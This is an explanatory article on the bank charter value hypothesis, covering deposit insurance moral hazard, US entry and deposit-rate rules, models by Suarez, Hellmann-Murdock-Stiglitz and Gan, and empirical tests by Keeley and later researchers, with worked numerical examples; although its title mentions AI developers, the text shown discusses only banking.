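# The charter value hypothesis: whether limiting entry made banks take fewer risks, and whether it would do so for AI developers

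## What is a bank charter worth, and why might its value make a bank careful?

In banking economics, the charter value hypothesis is that banks take fewer risks when their charters are worth more. A charter is the licence from a state or federal regulator that lets a firm operate as a bank or as a savings-and-loan (a US deposit-taking institution that specialised in home mortgages). If regulators issue few charters, the firms that hold them face little competition and can expect good profits for years. The owners lose most of those future profits if the bank fails, so they have a reason to keep it safe. That reason weakens when competition makes the charter worth less.

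Economists took up the idea to explain why banks and savings-and-loans in the United States failed in large numbers in the 1980s but not in the preceding decades, even though federal deposit insurance dated from the Banking Act of 1933. This insurance, a government guarantee that depositors are repaid if their bank fails, began as a temporary policy that paid a depositor at most $2,500, according to *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2017), and soon became permanent. The guarantee gives banks a reason to take too much risk. Still, *Imperfect competition, risk taking, and regulation in banking* (Matutes and Vives, 2000) describes a long period of stability from the 1940s to the 1970s. Through the 1970s the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the scheme for banks, had expenses of only about $50 million to $200 million a year, according to the Federal Reserve Bank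 of San Francisco's *Regulating Bank Capital* (1987).

In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) gave the best-known answer, that more competition lowered charter values and banks responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital. In a working paper two years earlier, Keeley had asked why major problems arose in the early 1980s "and not sooner".

### Why insurance rewards gambling

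A bank borrows from depositors at one interest rate and lends at a higher one. Its profit is the difference, less its running costs and the loans that borrowers never repay. Most of the money it lends comes from depositors. The rest is capital, the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or the deposit insurer lose anything. A bank with 100 of loans, 95 of deposits and 5 of capital can lose 5 on its loans and still repay its depositors. If it loses more, it is insolvent, and because the owners have limited liability, they do not have to make up the shortfall.

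Suppose this bank can choose between two sets of loans (the figures are invented, and leave out deposit interest). The safe loans pay back 102 for certain, so the owners keep 7 after repaying depositors. The risky loans pay back either 120 or 75, with equal chances. Their average is 97.5, less than the bank lent. But the owners keep 25 in the good case, and in the bad case they get nothing and the insurer covers the 20 still owed to depositors. On average, the owners get 12.5 from the risky loans, 5.5 more than from the safe ones, and the insurer loses 10. In the literature on bank risk, gambling means choosing a riskier asset with a lower expected return because the owners keep the gains and others bear the losses.

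A bank can have this incentive even when taking more risk does not lower the average return. In the model of Matutes and Vives, every portfolio has the same average return, and a bank chooses only how widely the returns spread around it. A wider spread raises the bank's expected margin and lowers the expected return to an uninsured depositor.

An uninsured depositor has good reason to watch the bank, and to ask for a higher rate or leave if its loans look doubtful, while an insured depositor has almost none. The insurer could discourage risk instead by charging risky banks more, but the FDIC in those decades charged a flat premium regardless of risk. Economists call the result moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else bears part of the loss.

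More capital or a valuable charter can remove the incentive to gamble in the example. If the owners had put in 25 and depositors 75, the bad case would wipe out the owners but cost the insurer nothing. The owners would then get 22.5 on average from the risky loans and 27 from the safe ones, so they would choose the safe ones. Now suppose the owners have put in only 5, as before, but expect future profits worth 20 today if the bank stays open. The risky loans give them an even chance of losing those profits, an average loss of 10, which outweighs the 5.5 they gain by gambling. They prefer the safe loans only if the charter is worth more than 11.

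### What happened when states insured deposits

The argument so far assumes that insurance makes banks riskier. Many studies have compared countries with and without deposit insurance and found more bank trouble in those with it, but a country may adopt insurance because its banks are already shaky. Eight US states provide a better comparison. Between 1907 and 1917 they passed laws to insure deposits at the banks they chartered. The Supreme Court ruled that national banks, which hold federal charters, could not join, so insured and uninsured banks did business in the same towns, with the same weather and crop prices.

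In a 2016 working paper, later published in the *Journal of Finance* (2019), Calomiris and Jaremski used balance sheets from 1900 to 1920 for about 9,000 state banks and 1,900 national banks. They compared insured banks with national banks in the same states, and with state and national banks in neighbouring states without insurance. Insured banks gained about 31 percent more deposits and 25 percent more loans than expected from the comparison. They also cut their cash by about 3.5 percentage points of assets and their capital by about 2.6 points, which left them less able to absorb a loss.

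At uninsured state banks, deposits grew more slowly when the bank had lent out more of its assets, held more foreclosed property or had less capital. At insured banks these warning signs had almost no effect on deposit growth. Nebraska and South Dakota both passed deposit insurance laws in 1909, but the laws had no practical effect until 1911 and 1916. Deposits moved towards state banks when the insurance started, which makes it harder to argue that a regional boom produced both the laws and the growth.

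When crop prices collapsed after the First World War, all of these schemes suspended payment during the 1920s, and depositors lost money in all but the Texas one. Calomiris and Jaremski cite a 2015 paper by Felipe Aldunate, which compared three pairs of states a year before and a year after insurance and found faster deposit growth but no rise in risk or failures. They attribute the difference from their own findings to his small sample and to the wartime boom in the years he used. That is plausible, but the boom matters to their results too. Cash ratios fell by only 0.4 points in the years before the war, and they estimate that differences in local crop prices account for one third to two thirds of the total effect.

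Insured banks, then, took most of their extra risk where and when they had tempting risks to take. This suggests an explanation for the puzzle of the 1980s that doesn't involve charters. Insurance may have rewarded gambling all along, but banks had few good opportunities to gamble until then. Pyle, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco in the 1980s, made a similar argument when he warned that deregulation had given insured institutions more opportunities to exploit deposit insurance. A test of the charter value hypothesis has to separate the effect of having less to lose from the effect of having more ways to gamble.

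The state schemes are also an imperfect guide to the FDIC. No state guaranteed the funds, and the insured banks were mostly small, single-office lenders that depended on one or two crops. More recent evidence points the same way but is less direct. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) reviews US failures back to 1863 and finds that weak banks fail with or without a run by depositors. Before federal insurance, the average failing bank lost 14 percent of its deposits just before it failed. Since then the figure has been about 2 percent, so a failing bank now usually stays open until a supervisor decides to close it, which can be longer than it should. The paper also cites a study of Denmark, which temporarily insured all deposits without limit during the 2008 financial crisis. Money flowed disproportionately to weaker banks with riskier loans.

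There is stronger evidence that deposit insurance removes the penalty for risk than that insured banks seek risk whenever they can. Insurance also does more than add risk. Murton (1989) argues in *Bank Intermediation, Bank Runs, and Deposit Insurance* that its main purpose is to prevent bank runs, which do damage of their own.

### How the United States limited entry and prices

From the 1930s to the 1970s, several kinds of rules restrained competition among American banks. Some were entry limits, which make it harder for a new competitor to open, and the most obvious of these was the charter requirement. Anyone who wanted to start a bank had to apply to either the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal office that charters national banks, or a state agency. Until the 1930s these offices competed for applicants, and a group that one rejected could try the other. The creation of the FDIC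 made that harder, because a new state bank that wanted insurance now needed either FDIC approval or Federal Reserve membership. The Banking Act of 1935 added a test of need, which let federal officials refuse an applicant if they judged that the community already had enough banks.

From 1921 to 1935, leaving out 1933 and 1934, when many closed banks reopened, the number of banks opening each year averaged about 1.7 percent of those already in business. The average fell to 0.7 percent from 1936 to 1962, then returned to about its earlier level from 1962 to 1983. James Saxon, who became Comptroller in late 1961, granted charters much more readily than his predecessors, although the rise did not last through his term and resumed only in 1968. Higher bank profits might also have drawn in more applicants, but they seem unlikely to have done so for twenty years. If openings are the right measure,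 banks had largely lost their protection from new competitors two decades before the wave of failures.

The limits on where a bank could do business lasted longer. Whichever charter a bank chose, the states effectively controlled where it could expand, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond explains, and most states forbade outside banks to open branches. The McFadden Act of 1927 had given the states authority over national banks' branches too. Jayaratne and Strahan report that as late as 1975 no state let an out-of-state bank holding company (a firm that owns banks) buy one of its banks, and only 14 allowed branching across the whole state. These rules stopped established banks from entering new towns, which protected the banks already there even when new charters were easy to get.

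Safety and self-interest were both reasons for these restrictions. *Entry into U.S. Banking Markets* quotes the view that they were a form of insurance against a high rate of failure. In *The Benefits of Branching* (1997), Jayaratne and Strahan suggest that inefficient banks probably supported branching limits because the limits kept competitors out, and they cite research showing that states with many weakly capitalised small banks favoured the McFadden Act.

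Congress introduced ceilings on deposit interest rates in the 1930s. People generally call them Regulation Q, after the Federal Reserve rule that put them into effect. The ceilings limited price competition, since a bank could not win customers by paying more than the ceiling, but they did not stop new banks from opening.

A ceiling on deposit rates raises banks' long-run profits only if something limits entry, but an entry limit can raise profits without a ceiling. Accounts of deregulation often don't distinguish between the two. If anyone can enter the market, a ceiling makes deposits cheap and banking very profitable, so new banks open. Banks can't compete on interest, so they compete with more branches, longer hours and free services until the extra cost has used up the extra profit. If the market is closed to newcomers, the existing banks also spend more on service, but each improvement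 costs more than the last, so they stop before they have spent all of the gain. Matutes and Vives note that by 1983 every US deposit-taking institution could compete freely on rates. How much profit the banks lost as a result depends on how closed their markets still were.

### Three links

According to the charter value hypothesis, limits on entry raise banks' rents, higher rents raise charter value, and higher charter value leads banks to take fewer risks. Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true.

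Limiting charters produces rents, or profits above what a competitive market would allow, only if customers have no alternatives. But by the early 1980s, savings-and-loans were acquiring bank-like powers, stockbrokers such as Merrill Lynch offered substitutes for deposits, and the number of bank and savings-and-loan offices had almost tripled in about thirty years.

Charter value, or franchise value, is the present value of the future profits a bank expects from staying open, most of which its owners lose if it fails. Present value counts a dollar expected in ten years as less than a dollar expected next year. Rents, the extra profits a bank earns when competition is limited, add little to charter value if owners expect to lose them soon, however large they are today. Rents are also only one source of charter value. A savings-and-loan's charter gave it access to cheap loans from the Federal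 Home Loan Banks, a government-sponsored lending system, and to underpriced deposit insurance. A charter can therefore keep its value in a market open to new banks, or lose it while the entry rules stay the same. Underpriced deposit insurance also rewards risk-taking, which complicates the theory because part of a charter's value may come from that subsidy.

Charter value does not appear on balance sheets, so researchers usually infer it from Tobin's q, a firm's market value divided by the book value of its assets. Suppose the bank has 100 of assets and 95 of deposits, and investors will pay 12 for shares whose book value is 5. The market value of the whole firm is 95 plus 12, or 107, and q is 1.07. The extra 7 is roughly what investors think the bank is worth beyond the assets on its books. This measure is rough because q also changes when old loans are recorded at out-of-date values, and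 because it does not separate rents from the value of good management or the insurance subsidy.

A charter can be valuable without making a bank careful. In the example, the owners turned down the gamble only when the charter was worth more than 11, so a charter worth 4 would not have changed their choice. The hypothesis also assumes that the people choosing the loans care about the owners' losses, which hired managers with few shares may not, and that failure takes the charter away. Regulators sometimes let an insolvent institution stay open, which is called forbearance. Owners who expect forbearance can gamble without risking much of their future profit.

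## How does the argument work when it is written out as a model?

In the earlier example, the owners refused a gamble because it put a charter worth 20 at risk, but that value was assumed. A charter's value comes from future profits, which depend on what the bank pays its depositors, how many rivals it has and how likely it is to survive. Its chance of survival depends in turn on the risks it takes. Economists added these factors to the calculation a few at a time.

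### From a fixed charter value to a calculated one

Buser, Chen and Kane, in *Federal Deposit Insurance, Regulatory Policy, and Optimal Bank Capital* (1981), asked why the FDIC charged so little for its insurance. They argued that banks also bear an implicit premium through capital standards and supervision, which are stricter for riskier banks. A bank accepts this burden only as long as being insured is worth more to it, so the argument already depends on the bank having something to lose.

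Marcus (1984), in *Deregulation and bank financial policy*, included the charter's value in the bank's decision and found that the best policy could be either extreme caution or extreme risk. The standard view, that an insured bank does best by exploiting its insurance, had left the charter out. Marcus's model covers a single period and takes the charter's value as given, so it can't show how that value changes when a rival opens or a regulator demands more capital.

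Suarez (1994), in *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, let the bank carry on indefinitely, so that its value comes out of the model. In each period the bank chooses how many deposits to take, how much capital to hold and how risky a portfolio to buy, within the regulator's limits. If its assets then fall short of its debts, the regulator closes it. The value of an open bank, v, is the solution to this equation:

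v = expected profit this period + (probability of survival × v) / (1 + interest rate)

The same v appears on both sides because a bank that survives faces the same choice again, with the same prospects. The last term is the charter value.

Under perfect competition expected profits are zero, so v is zero and the threat of closure has no effect on what the bank does. To get a positive v, Suarez gave the bank a local monopoly over deposits. He found that the bank chooses a portfolio with no risk when v is above a critical value, and otherwise takes the most risk the rules allow and holds as little capital as it can. More market power raises v, while a higher interest rate lowers it by making future profits count for less.

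A bank's profits could therefore shrink for years without any visible change in its behaviour, until one more small drop made it switch to taking high risks. Suarez suggested that this explains why savings-and-loans got into trouble so suddenly after decades of stability, although he did not test the idea on data. If banks differ in market power, they switch at different times, so the industry changes more gradually.

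His model also implies that share prices can be a misleading measure of charter value. If a regulator loosens the limits on risky assets, a bank may switch to the risky policy and become more valuable to its owners at the same time. Tobin's q could then rise along with risk.

### When does prudence pay?

In *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) limit a bank's portfolio choice to two assets, so the condition for prudence can be worked out by hand. The regulator cannot see which asset a bank buys, but at the end of each period it inspects the balance sheet and revokes the charter of any bank that cannot repay its depositors in full. Because deposits are insured, depositors choose a bank only by its interest rate.

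Take a bank with no capital, and measure all returns gross, so that 1.08 means a dollar comes back as $1.08. The model needs five quantities:

- α, the return on the safe asset, here 1.08
- γ, the return on the gamble if it succeeds, here 1.15
- θ, the probability that it succeeds, here 0.9 (if it fails, it returns nothing)
- δ, the discount factor, here 0.9, so that the owners value a dollar next year at 90 cents today
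- r, the amount the bank owes next year on each dollar deposited

The gamble returns 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035 on average, less than the safe asset. Per dollar of deposits, the bank earns α − r from the safe asset and expects θ(γ − r) from the gamble, since it repays depositors only if the gamble succeeds. If the bank always buys the safe asset, its profits from this year on are worth (α − r)/(1 − δ) today. If it fails this year, it loses the profits from next year on, which are worth δ(α − r)/(1 − δ) today.

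The bank stays prudent if the extra profit from gambling for one year is no greater than the probability of failure times the future profits it would lose:

θ(γ − r) − (α − r) ≤ (1 − θ) × δ(α − r)/(1 − δ)

The left side simplifies to (1 − θ)r − (α − θγ). The first part is the repayment that the bank expects to leave to the insurer, and the second is the average return it gives up by gambling. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ)/(1 − θ) and collecting the terms in r gives the highest deposit rate at which prudence pays, written r̂:

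r ≤ r̂ = (1 − δ)(α − θγ)/(1 − θ) + δα

Bizzotto's 2016 teaching note, *Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000)*, arrives at the same expression. With the numbers above, r̂ is 0.1 × 0.045/0.1 + 0.9 × 1.08 = 0.045 + 0.972 = 1.017, an interest rate of 1.7 percent. The table shows the comparison for three deposit rates, in dollars per $100 of deposits.

| Deposit rate | Profit from safe asset | Expected profit from gamble | One-year gain from gambling | Expected loss of future profits | Choice |
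|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 6.50 | 12.15 | 5.65 | 5.85 | safe |
| 1.7% | 6.30 | 11.97 | 5.67 | 5.67 | indifferent |
| 4% | 4.00 | 9.90 | 5.90 | 3.60 | gamble |

The gain from gambling is almost the same in all three rows, but a bank that pays its depositors 4 percent has much less profit to lose.

The result depends heavily on how patient the owners are. If they value next year's dollar at 95 cents instead of 90, the ceiling on prudent deposit rates rises from 1.7 to almost 4.9 percent, and the bank that pays 4 percent becomes safe. If they value it at less than about 87 cents, the bank would gamble even if it paid no interest.

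Banks compete for deposits by raising their rates until the extra deposits no longer make up for the thinner margin. If each bank holds no capital and buys the safe asset, they end up paying r = αε/(1 + ε), where ε is the percentage by which one bank's deposits grow when it alone raises r by 1 percent. When ε is 16, banks pay about 1.6 percent and stay safe. When ε is 26, they would pay 4 percent, but at that rate each would rather gamble, so the market cannot settle with every bank being prudent. In the model, enough competition always leads to gambling.

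Owners look ahead, so a bank may change its behaviour before its profits fall. In a companion paper, *Franchise Value and the Dynamics of Financial Liberalization*, Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (1999) argue that announcing future competition lowers charter value at once. Suppose the bank that pays 1.5 percent learns that it can keep doing so this year and for the next five, after which competition will push the rate to 4 percent. The value of its future profits falls from $65 to about $60 per $100 of deposits, even if it responds as profitably as it can. The expected loss from gambling falls from $5.85 to about $5.40, which is less than the $5.65 gain, so the bank gambles this year, before any competitor has arrived. For this reason, the 1999 paper recommends that regulators temporarily tighten their rules before relaxing them.

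### What capital adds and what it takes away

Now let the regulator require k dollars of capital for every dollar of deposits. The bank invests 1 + k dollars, and its owners could have earned a gross return of ρ on their own money elsewhere. Hellmann and colleagues assume that ρ is greater than α. Otherwise, they argue, banks would willingly hold as much capital as a regulator could want, and gambling would not be the problem it is. The highest prudent deposit rate becomes:

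r̂(k) = (1 − δ)(1 + k)(α − θγ)/(1 − θ) + δ[α(1 + k) − ρk]

Setting k to zero gives back 1.017. The effect of adding capital is the sum of two opposing terms:

change in r̂ for each unit of k = (1 − δ)(α − θγ)/(1 − θ) − δ(ρ − α)

The positive term, which Hellmann and colleagues call the capital-at-risk effect, is the benefit of the owners having their own money at stake. In the example it is 0.045. The negative term is the franchise-value effect. The bank earns 1.08 on money that costs its owners ρ, so its profit is lower every year and its charter is worth less.

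If ρ is 1.12, the franchise-value effect is 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036. This is smaller than 0.045, so more capital raises the ceiling. If ρ is 1.15, the effect is 0.063, which is larger than 0.045, so more capital lowers the ceiling. The two effects cancel out when ρ is 1.13.

With $10 of capital per $100 of deposits, the ceiling rises from 1.7 to 1.79 percent if capital is cheaper and falls to 1.52 percent if it costs 1.15. A bank that paid 1.6 percent and held no capital would be safe, but it would start to gamble if it had to hold capital at the higher cost and still paid 1.6 percent.

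Capital rules can still work when capital is more expensive, because they also lower the deposit rate. A bank that must raise costly capital alongside each new deposit gains less from that deposit and bids less for it. In the earlier market, where ε is 26 and banks with no capital would pay 4 percent, the deposit rate falls as banks hold more capital. With ρ at 1.12, it meets the ceiling when banks hold about $48 of capital per $100 of deposits. By then the rate has dropped from 4 to about 2.1 percent, while the ceiling has risen only from 1.7 to 2.1, so most of the improvement comes from lower deposit rates.

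A capital requirement may also make capital more expensive, because investors will ask for a higher return if every bank has to sell more shares. If the additional money goes into loans, the return on lending will fall. Hellmann and colleagues show that both changes make prudence less attractive to banks. In the example, a requirement that pushed ρ from 1.12 to just over 1.13 would cancel the rise in the ceiling.

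Suarez, by contrast, found that a higher capital requirement always makes the safe policy more attractive. The results differ because the models use different costs of capital. In Suarez's model, owners who put money into the bank give up only the risk-free rate, and the bank's assets earn that same rate on average, so capital has no net cost for a safe bank. The case for charter value over capital rules therefore depends partly on how far the cost of capital exceeds the return on bank assets in practice.

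### Why add a ceiling on deposit rates?

The $48 of capital would not be enough, because a bank can change its deposit rate and its portfolio together. At the ceiling, a bank with a fixed amount of deposits is indifferent between the two assets, because the gamble's higher expected earnings this year make up for the risk of closure. Without capital, it expects to earn $11.97 per $100 of deposits from the gamble and $6.30 from the safe asset. If its rivals are all prudent, it can offer a slightly higher rate, draw deposits from them and gamble with the larger sum. Hellmann and colleagues call this market stealing. To prevent it by capital rules alone, a regulator has to require more capital than would otherwise be needed to keep banks prudent.

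A ceiling on deposit rates prevents it directly. In the example, a ceiling of 1.7 percent keeps every bank prudent even with no capital. The authors prove that for any policy that relies on capital requirements alone, some combination of a capital requirement and a deposit-rate ceiling makes at least one party better off and no one worse off. The combination gives depositors the same rate but lets banks hold less capital, which is costly.

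Sometimes depositors also gain from a ceiling on deposit rates. When ρ is 1.15, capital rules alone would have to require more than $46 of capital per $100 of deposits and would push the deposit rate below 0.9 percent. Depositors would prefer the 1.7 percent ceiling, and banks would earn more under it too. Matutes and Vives get a related result from a model with no future periods, so banks have no charter to lose. With flat-rate insurance and intense competition, they find that deposit rates are too high even if a bank failure causes no wider damage, and that regulators need to restrict both the rates and the assets that banks may hold.

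Regulation Q, the US ceiling on deposit rates, is the obvious test of this advice, and Hellmann and colleagues concede that it went badly in the 1970s. The ceiling was a fixed nominal rate, and inflation rose above it after the 1973 oil shock. Depositors lost purchasing power, which encouraged them to move their money elsewhere. Hellmann and colleagues suggest instead a ceiling set at a fixed premium over the yield on Treasury securities of the same maturity. It would be higher than the rate careful banks pay but lower than the rate a gambling bank would offer, so it would restrain only the gambling bank. A regulator would need to know a good deal about banks' costs to find that range, and a ceiling set too high would have no effect.

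Limiting entry also raises charter values in this model, but each bank can still raise its deposit rate to attract deposits from its rivals, so Hellmann and colleagues conclude that entry limits cannot produce the most efficient outcome.

A ceiling can still fail if entry is easy. In the example without capital, banks invest prudently only if a charter is worth at least $63 per $100 of deposits. If opening a bank costs only $40 per $100, new banks will keep opening until a charter is worth $40, and every bank will gamble. The proposed remedy is a licence fee large enough to make up the difference.

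### Very safe or very risky

Hellmann and colleagues give banks only two assets to choose from, so all-or-nothing behaviour is built into their model. Marcus and Suarez let banks choose any level of risk and still find that banks choose either the least or the most, which economists call the "bang-bang" prediction.

Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, sets out a short model in the style of Marcus that shows why. Gan divides charter value into the rents on loans the bank has already made and the profits it expects from future opportunities. Suppose a shock wipes out the rents on existing loans. The owners are then left with two claims that pull in opposite directions. Their insurance is worth more the riskier the bank is. Their future opportunities, worth p if the bank survives and nothing if it fails, are worth more the safer it is. Whether a little more risk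 would benefit them depends on how p compares with this critical value:

σ²D / (ln(I/D) + σ²/2)

Here I is the value of the bank's assets, D is its deposits and σ is the volatility of the assets, roughly the spread of a year's returns. If p is above the critical value, the owners want less risk, and if p is below it, they want more.

The critical value rises with risk. For a bank with assets of 103 and deposits of 100, it is about 8 at a volatility of 5 percent. If the bank's prospects are worth 20, it will cut its risk, and at 3 percent the critical value is only 3, so it has even more reason to keep cutting. If its prospects are worth 4, it will add risk, and at 10 percent the critical value is 29, so it has even more reason to keep adding. The bank is therefore worth least to its owners at some intermediate level of risk, and its value rises as risk moves away from that level in either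 direction.

After a severe shock, banks with good prospects should become much safer and banks with poor prospects much riskier, and the gap between them should widen. This is more specific than predicting that banks with less charter value take more risk, so it is easier to test. Gan tested it on Texas savings-and-loans after the property market there collapsed in the 1980s. Real banks can't reach the extremes immediately, because they need time to sell old loans and raise new money.

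### What the argument takes for granted

Hellmann and colleagues rule out forbearance by assuming that the regulator sees every insolvency and acts on it at once. In the example, the bank that pays 1.5 percent is close to the point where it would gamble, so a one-in-twenty chance that the regulator would leave it open after a failed gamble would be enough to make it do so.

Suarez found that a seemingly milder concession can do as much harm. Suppose the owners of an insolvent bank may keep the charter if they pay in the missing money. A shortfall of 10 then costs them 10, whereas under strict closure it would cost them a charter worth 65. Because small losses no longer bring a large penalty, the owners become willing to take risks again. In his model, they then avoid risk only if the charter, discounted to today, is worth at least as much as everything the bank owes its depositors. He adds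 that the threat of closure does not discipline a bank that regulators consider too big to fail, however large its rents.

The models also leave out hired managers. Gan points out that managers may be more cautious than shareholders, but that bad managers may take large risks in the hope of looking like good ones. This is one reason Gan studied savings-and-loans, where insiders owned more of the shares than at commercial banks.

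Finally, Hellmann and colleagues assume that the profits a bank stands to lose come from safe lending. The safe asset returns 1.08 however many rivals the bank has, because banks in the model compete only for deposits. If banks with market power charge borrowers more, and borrowers respond by taking bigger risks, protecting banks from competition could make their loans riskier, as some later models conclude.

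Profits can also come from gambling. The bank that pays 4 percent would be worth $40 per $100 of deposits if it always bought the safe asset. If it gambles every year, it is worth about $52 to its owners, while the insurer expects to lose $10.40 in the first year alone. Investors would put a high price on this charter, but its value would not stop the bank from gambling.

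## What did Keeley's 1990 study find, and how well has it held up?

In the models, a bank's caution depends on future profits that nobody can observe directly. Keeley inferred those profits from share prices, using Tobin's q for 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. During that period many states relaxed their limits on branching, and by the end of it banks were failing in large numbers. Any connection between the two should be visible in the data on these companies.

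Keeley pooled the data for all the companies and years. He first compared q with the rules on branching and entry in each company's state, to see whether q fell where the law let in more competitors. He then tested whether companies with a lower q held less capital and paid more to borrow from uninsured lenders.

State laws are useful for this purpose because states changed them at different times. A recession or a rise in interest rates affects banks everywhere, but a new branching law in one state has little effect on banks in states that kept their old laws. The comparison would mislead if states tended to change their laws because their banks were already in trouble. It also leaves out most small banks, because q can be calculated only for companies with traded shares.

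### Branching laws, capital and the price of uninsured money

*Sources of Bank Charter Value* (Furlong and Kwan, 2006) summarises the first step of Keeley's study. Average q in his sample fell sharply in the 1970s and had recovered only partly by the mid-1980s. It tended to fall when a state relaxed its limits on branching within its borders. Keeley found no statistically significant effect when a state relaxed its limits on banks from other states, so chance could account for any difference.

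The result for out-of-state banks fits the hypothesis poorly, because these banks are new competitors too. One possible reason is that opening a state to outsiders also brings in buyers. The prospect of being acquired makes a bank worth more to its shareholders, which can hide a fall in its expected profits. The data on interstate competition are also more limited, covering at most eleven years, because no state admitted out-of-state holding companies in 1975.

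In the second step, Keeley found that companies with a higher q held more capital and paid lower interest on large certificates of deposit, which are fixed-term deposits of $100,000 or more. Insurance did not fully cover these deposits, so their holders could lose money if the bank failed and had reason to ask for a higher rate from a bank that looked unsafe. The rate therefore reflects depositors' view of the bank's risk of default.

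The capital result is weaker than it sounds, because Keeley measured capital at market value. The bank in the earlier example has 100 of assets, 95 of deposits and shares worth 12, so its q is 1.07 and the market value of its capital is 11.2 percent of the market value of the firm. If investors come to expect lower profits and the shares fall to 7, q drops to 1.02 and the capital ratio to 6.9 percent, even though the bank has paid out no capital and changed no loans. Keeley's hypothesis is that banks respond to a less valuable charter, but some of the relationship between q and the capital ratio would appear even if they did nothing.

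The result for certificates of deposit is harder to explain away, but it has problems too. A bank that pays lower interest on its funds earns more, which raises q, so low rates may be partly a cause of high q. It is also unclear how closely investors watched banks at the time. *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* (Furlong and Kwan, 2005) cites two studies of subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its depositors. One found no sign before 1989 that investors charged riskier banks more, while the other found that they already did so in the mid-1980s. If holders of large certificates gave little attention to risk, Keeley's measure was noisy, though this kind of noise would usually hide a relationship rather than create one.

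Some of the extra risk in Keeley's period may also have come from events that banks did not foresee. Frederick Furlong noted that large banking organisations had more capital in the 1980s but probably also riskier assets, because of trouble with energy loans, real estate loans and loans to developing countries, and because financial markets were more volatile. He thought the added risk might have cancelled part or all of the benefit of the added capital. A bank that lent to an oil company when oil was expensive may have been gambling or simply making the same mistake as other lenders.

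### What else moves Tobin's q?

Gan splits the market value of a bank into four parts:

market value = book value of assets + R + G + P

In Gan's model, charter value consists of R, the rents on existing loans, and G, the rents expected from future opportunities. P is the value of the government's deposit guarantee to the bank's owners. The guarantee works like a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price however little it is worth, because the owners of a failed bank can in effect hand its assets to the insurer, which takes on its debts. Tobin's q therefore rises with P as well as with R and G.

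Two banks can have the same q for opposite reasons. In this invented example, each has assets with a book value of 100.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Rents on existing loans (R) | 2 | 0 |
| Rents from future opportunities (G) | 4 | 1 |
| Value of the guarantee (P) | 1 | 6 |
| Market value | 107 | 107 |
| Tobin's q | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Charter value (R + G) | 6 | 1 |

Bank A has a charter worth protecting. Bank B's market value exceeds its book value by 7, but 6 of that comes from the guarantee. A researcher who looked only at q would treat the two banks as equally careful.

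The guarantee is worth more when the bank takes more risk. Suppose a bank has assets of 103 and deposits of 100, and the regulator inspects it once a year. Under the standard option-pricing formula, the guarantee is worth about 0.9 if asset volatility is 5 percent and about 2.7 if it is 10 percent. Doubling the volatility thus adds almost 0.02 to q, which is a large amount for a measure that often lies close to 1. This error biases the results against Keeley's hypothesis, because it raises q for risky banks and he expected them to have a lower q.

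Bad loans have the opposite effect. When borrowers stop paying, investors mark down the bank's shares, which lowers q until the bank writes off the loans. Researchers who measure risk by the share of loans in arrears will then find that banks with a low q are risky, although the bad loans caused the low q. Gan calls such a relationship "hard-wired". Measuring risk by share price volatility has a similar problem, because a fall in the share price lowers q and tends to be followed by larger price swings. Both measures partly reflect bad luck, since managers have limited control over which borrowers default or how investors react.

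Figures from 1990 suggest how much bad loans can affect measures of charter value. Furlong and Kwan's 2006 paper uses the ratio of the market value of a bank's equity to its book value, which moves closely with q. By the middle of 1990, this ratio was below one at more than half of the publicly traded bank holding companies. Taken literally, that means their charters had negative value, but the right to keep running a bank can't be worth less than nothing to owners with limited liability. Investors probably expected losses that the banks had not yet recorded.

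Economists often deal with an unreliable measure by using only the part of it that an outside factor explains, such as the differences in q that result from state branching laws. This should remove the effect of bad loans that have nothing to do with the law. Gan argues that it does not remove the effect of the guarantee, because charter value and the guarantee tend to move in opposite directions. If a branching law lowers a bank's charter value by 4, and the bank responds with riskier loans that raise the value of its guarantee by 1, q falls by only 3. The researcher then attributes the whole increase in risk to a loss of 3, so the estimate has the right sign but is a third too large. The direction of Keeley's results is therefore more trustworthy than their size.

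Even without laws limiting entry, a bank may have market power because rivals are far away, or because it knows things about its borrowers that other banks don't, which makes it hard for them to leave. Branching laws affect the distance to rivals much more than they affect this private knowledge. Gan points out that the effect of local competition is harder to detect when banks rely on such knowledge, although other research suggests that borrowers can switch banks cheaply and that banks earn only small profits from what they know.

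To get round these problems, Gan studied savings-and-loans, which have few repeat borrowers, and compared their behaviour before and after the Texas property collapse. Errors in q cancel out of this comparison if they were about the same in both periods.

### Later tests on American banks

Other economists had already repeated Keeley's second step, with mixed results. In Gan's summary, Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996) also found that banks with more valuable charters took less risk, while Saunders and Wilson (1996) and Galloway and colleagues (1997) found that the result depended on the period. None of these studies tested whether competition had lowered charter values in the first place. Gan wrote in 2004 that no earlier study had examined both halves of the argument, which is slightly unfair to Keeley, who did relate q to the branching laws.

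Gorton and Rosen (1995) raised a different objection, finding that the risks taken by well-capitalised banks did not fit the charter-value explanation. Owners with a lot of their own money in a bank should be careful even if its charter is worthless. They argued instead that bad managers are especially likely to gamble for the sake of their reputation when the industry is doing badly. Such a manager might gamble even at a bank with a valuable charter, since he would be losing other people's money.

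What regulators should do depends partly on whether owners or managers choose a bank's risks. Protecting the bank's profits gives owners a reason to be careful, but if managers choose the risks, it may only make it easier for a bad manager to keep the job. Studies of publicly traded banks usually can't distinguish the two cases because they lack data on how many shares the managers hold.

Furlong and Kwan published the largest of the early re-examinations in 2005. They followed 626 publicly traded holding companies from the second quarter of 1986 to the end of 2003, which gave them 22,436 quarterly observations, and divided the companies into three groups by size. They estimated each company's charter value from its efficiency and its mix of loans, deposits and fee income, then compared the estimate with four measures of risk: the ratio of capital to assets on the books, the share of loans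 in arrears or no longer earning interest, the part of share-price volatility that the stock market does not explain, and a score for the chance of failure based on share returns.

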